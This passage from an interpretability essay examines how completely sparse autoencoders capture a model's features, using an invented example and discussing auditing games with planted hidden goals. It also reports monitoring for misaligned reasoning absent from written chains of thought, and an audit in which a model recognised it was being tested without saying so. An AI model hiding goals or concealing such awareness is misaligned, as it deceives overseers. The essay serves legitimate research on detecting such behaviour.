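Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. If each latent stood for one true feature, each SAE would contain about 42% of the features, and 34% (0.58²) would be in neither. Their SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, so 49% of the features would be in neither.

The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, and features clearly aren't. The example below is invented:

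| | Common features | Rare features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance of getting a latent | 90% | 10% | 50% on average |
| In each dictionary | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| In both | 405 | 5 | 410 |
| In neither | 5 | 405 | 410 |

The two dictionaries share 410 of their 500 latents, so the method estimates that each covers 82% of the model's features, when each really covers 50%. It also estimates that the model has about 610 features, with about 20 in neither dictionary. In fact, 410 are in neither, and nearly all of those are rare.

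The error always goes in this direction when features differ in how easily an SAE finds them. If cᵢ is the chance that feature i gets a latent, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i^2}{\sum_i c_i} = \bar{c} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\bar{c}}$$

where c̄ is the true average coverage. The last term is the overestimate, and it disappears only if every feature has the same chance. In the table, it is 0.16/0.5, or 0.32. Real features do seem to differ in this way. In their embedding models, Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to have a match in every larger dictionary, and that features common in two sets of training data were more likely to match between SAEs trained on them.

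SAEs trained with different seeds also share the same loss function. If the sparsity penalty favours absorbing a general concept into more specific latents, it does so in every run, and the general concept's latent may have the same gaps each time. The two dictionaries would then agree closely even though both were wrong. Training on different data or with a different design would remove some of these shared biases, but any SAE still has to reconstruct activations from a few latents.

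Some other errors lower the overlap between runs and make coverage look worse than it is. A latent that represents nothing real is unlikely to have a match, and SAEs sometimes divide the same region of activation space differently in each run. The 42% estimate for Pythia could therefore be too low for features in general and still far too high for rare ones.

Reconstruction quality can't replace such an estimate. Bushnaq (2024) points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an SAE that captured only 50% or even 10% of a model's features might still make the model's predictions only slightly worse on the usual measure.

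A more direct approach is to plant something in a model and see whether people find it. Google DeepMind recommends such tests and describes one in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked others who didn't know the goal to discover it. Because the organisers know the answer, they can tell when it has been missed, which they couldn't do with a naturally occurring unknown. Repeating the test with many planted goals would estimate the recall of the whole audit, including the human part. However, planted goals may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves.

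### What researchers expect from discovery

In the discussion that Marks posted under Google DeepMind's report on harmful intent, the researcher Tom McGrath objected to the team's decision on the grounds that unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something new. Nanda replied that the original hopes for SAEs had been much more ambitious. People had wanted to find "unknown unknowns", things they didn't know to look for, but also to represent them crisply and ideally to decompose the model completely. He wrote that finding unknown unknowns remained promising, but was a weaker claim than those the team's experiments had tested. He leaned towards thinking that discovery should be the field's central focus, but saw good arguments on both sides.

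Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He saw most of the value in overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolates the part of interest. For example, a model's answers might reflect its estimate of what is correct, or its estimate of what people believe is correct. Researchers can name both mechanisms but may struggle to collect examples that separate them, because the two give the same answer whenever people are right. Another commenter doubted that collecting such examples would be a problem in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

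Low recall would hurt this use too. Without labelled data, researchers can't train a probe, so they depend on the dictionary having a latent for the concept and on that latent being described accurately. To remove the concept's influence by switching latents off, they also have to find any more specific latents that have absorbed part of the concept. This search is still easier than one for an unknown concept, because they know what they are looking for.

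Someone replying to Marks in the same thread compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. On this view, SAEs are useful for a quick first look at a model, but their results are inconsistent, with odd omissions and boundaries that people have to correct by hand. The commenter did not see SAEs as a way to discover the true directions the model uses, and thought a supervised method would probably give better results once someone has a hypothesis. The commenter also questioned whether SAEs generate hypotheses better than methods that don't need access to a model's activations, since an SAE must first be trained, which is expensive.

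Marks agreed with most of this. He wrote that he had underestimated how many people were excited about SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, which depends on exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability. He thought those people could reasonably feel that SAEs had underperformed. He had never expected that much from SAEs himself, and believed that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He added that in his own experiment on a model with a hidden goal, searching the model's training data by meaning had been a good alternative to SAEs.

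The comparison of sparse autoencoders with clustering fits the evidence on known concepts well. A clustering algorithm can reveal a group of customers a company didn't know about, but its output doesn't prove that no other groups exist.

Both of the large teams that developed SAEs have since moved away from trying to decompose models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering of models still seemed far out of reach, partly because the error in SAE reconstructions showed no sign of disappearing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

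Much of Anthropic's new work starts from a known target. It includes tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misaligned behaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning. Lindsey explains that this monitoring has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A monitor needs high recall because people will take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

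SAEs also have newer competitors for finding unknown concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so, which the researchers confirmed with independent methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the alternatives. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which a search by meaning requires. The method doesn't need a dictionary with a latent for each concept, but its descriptions can still leave concepts out.

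Other researchers have gone back to neurons, the units of the language model itself. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

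A list of a model's neurons can be complete in a way that a list of latents can't, because the model has a fixed number of neurons, while the latents depend on the autoencoder's seed and sparsity penalty. However, Shone and Dunlap report that models store facts across many neurons, so an auditor could read every neuron's description and still miss a concept that no single neuron represents.
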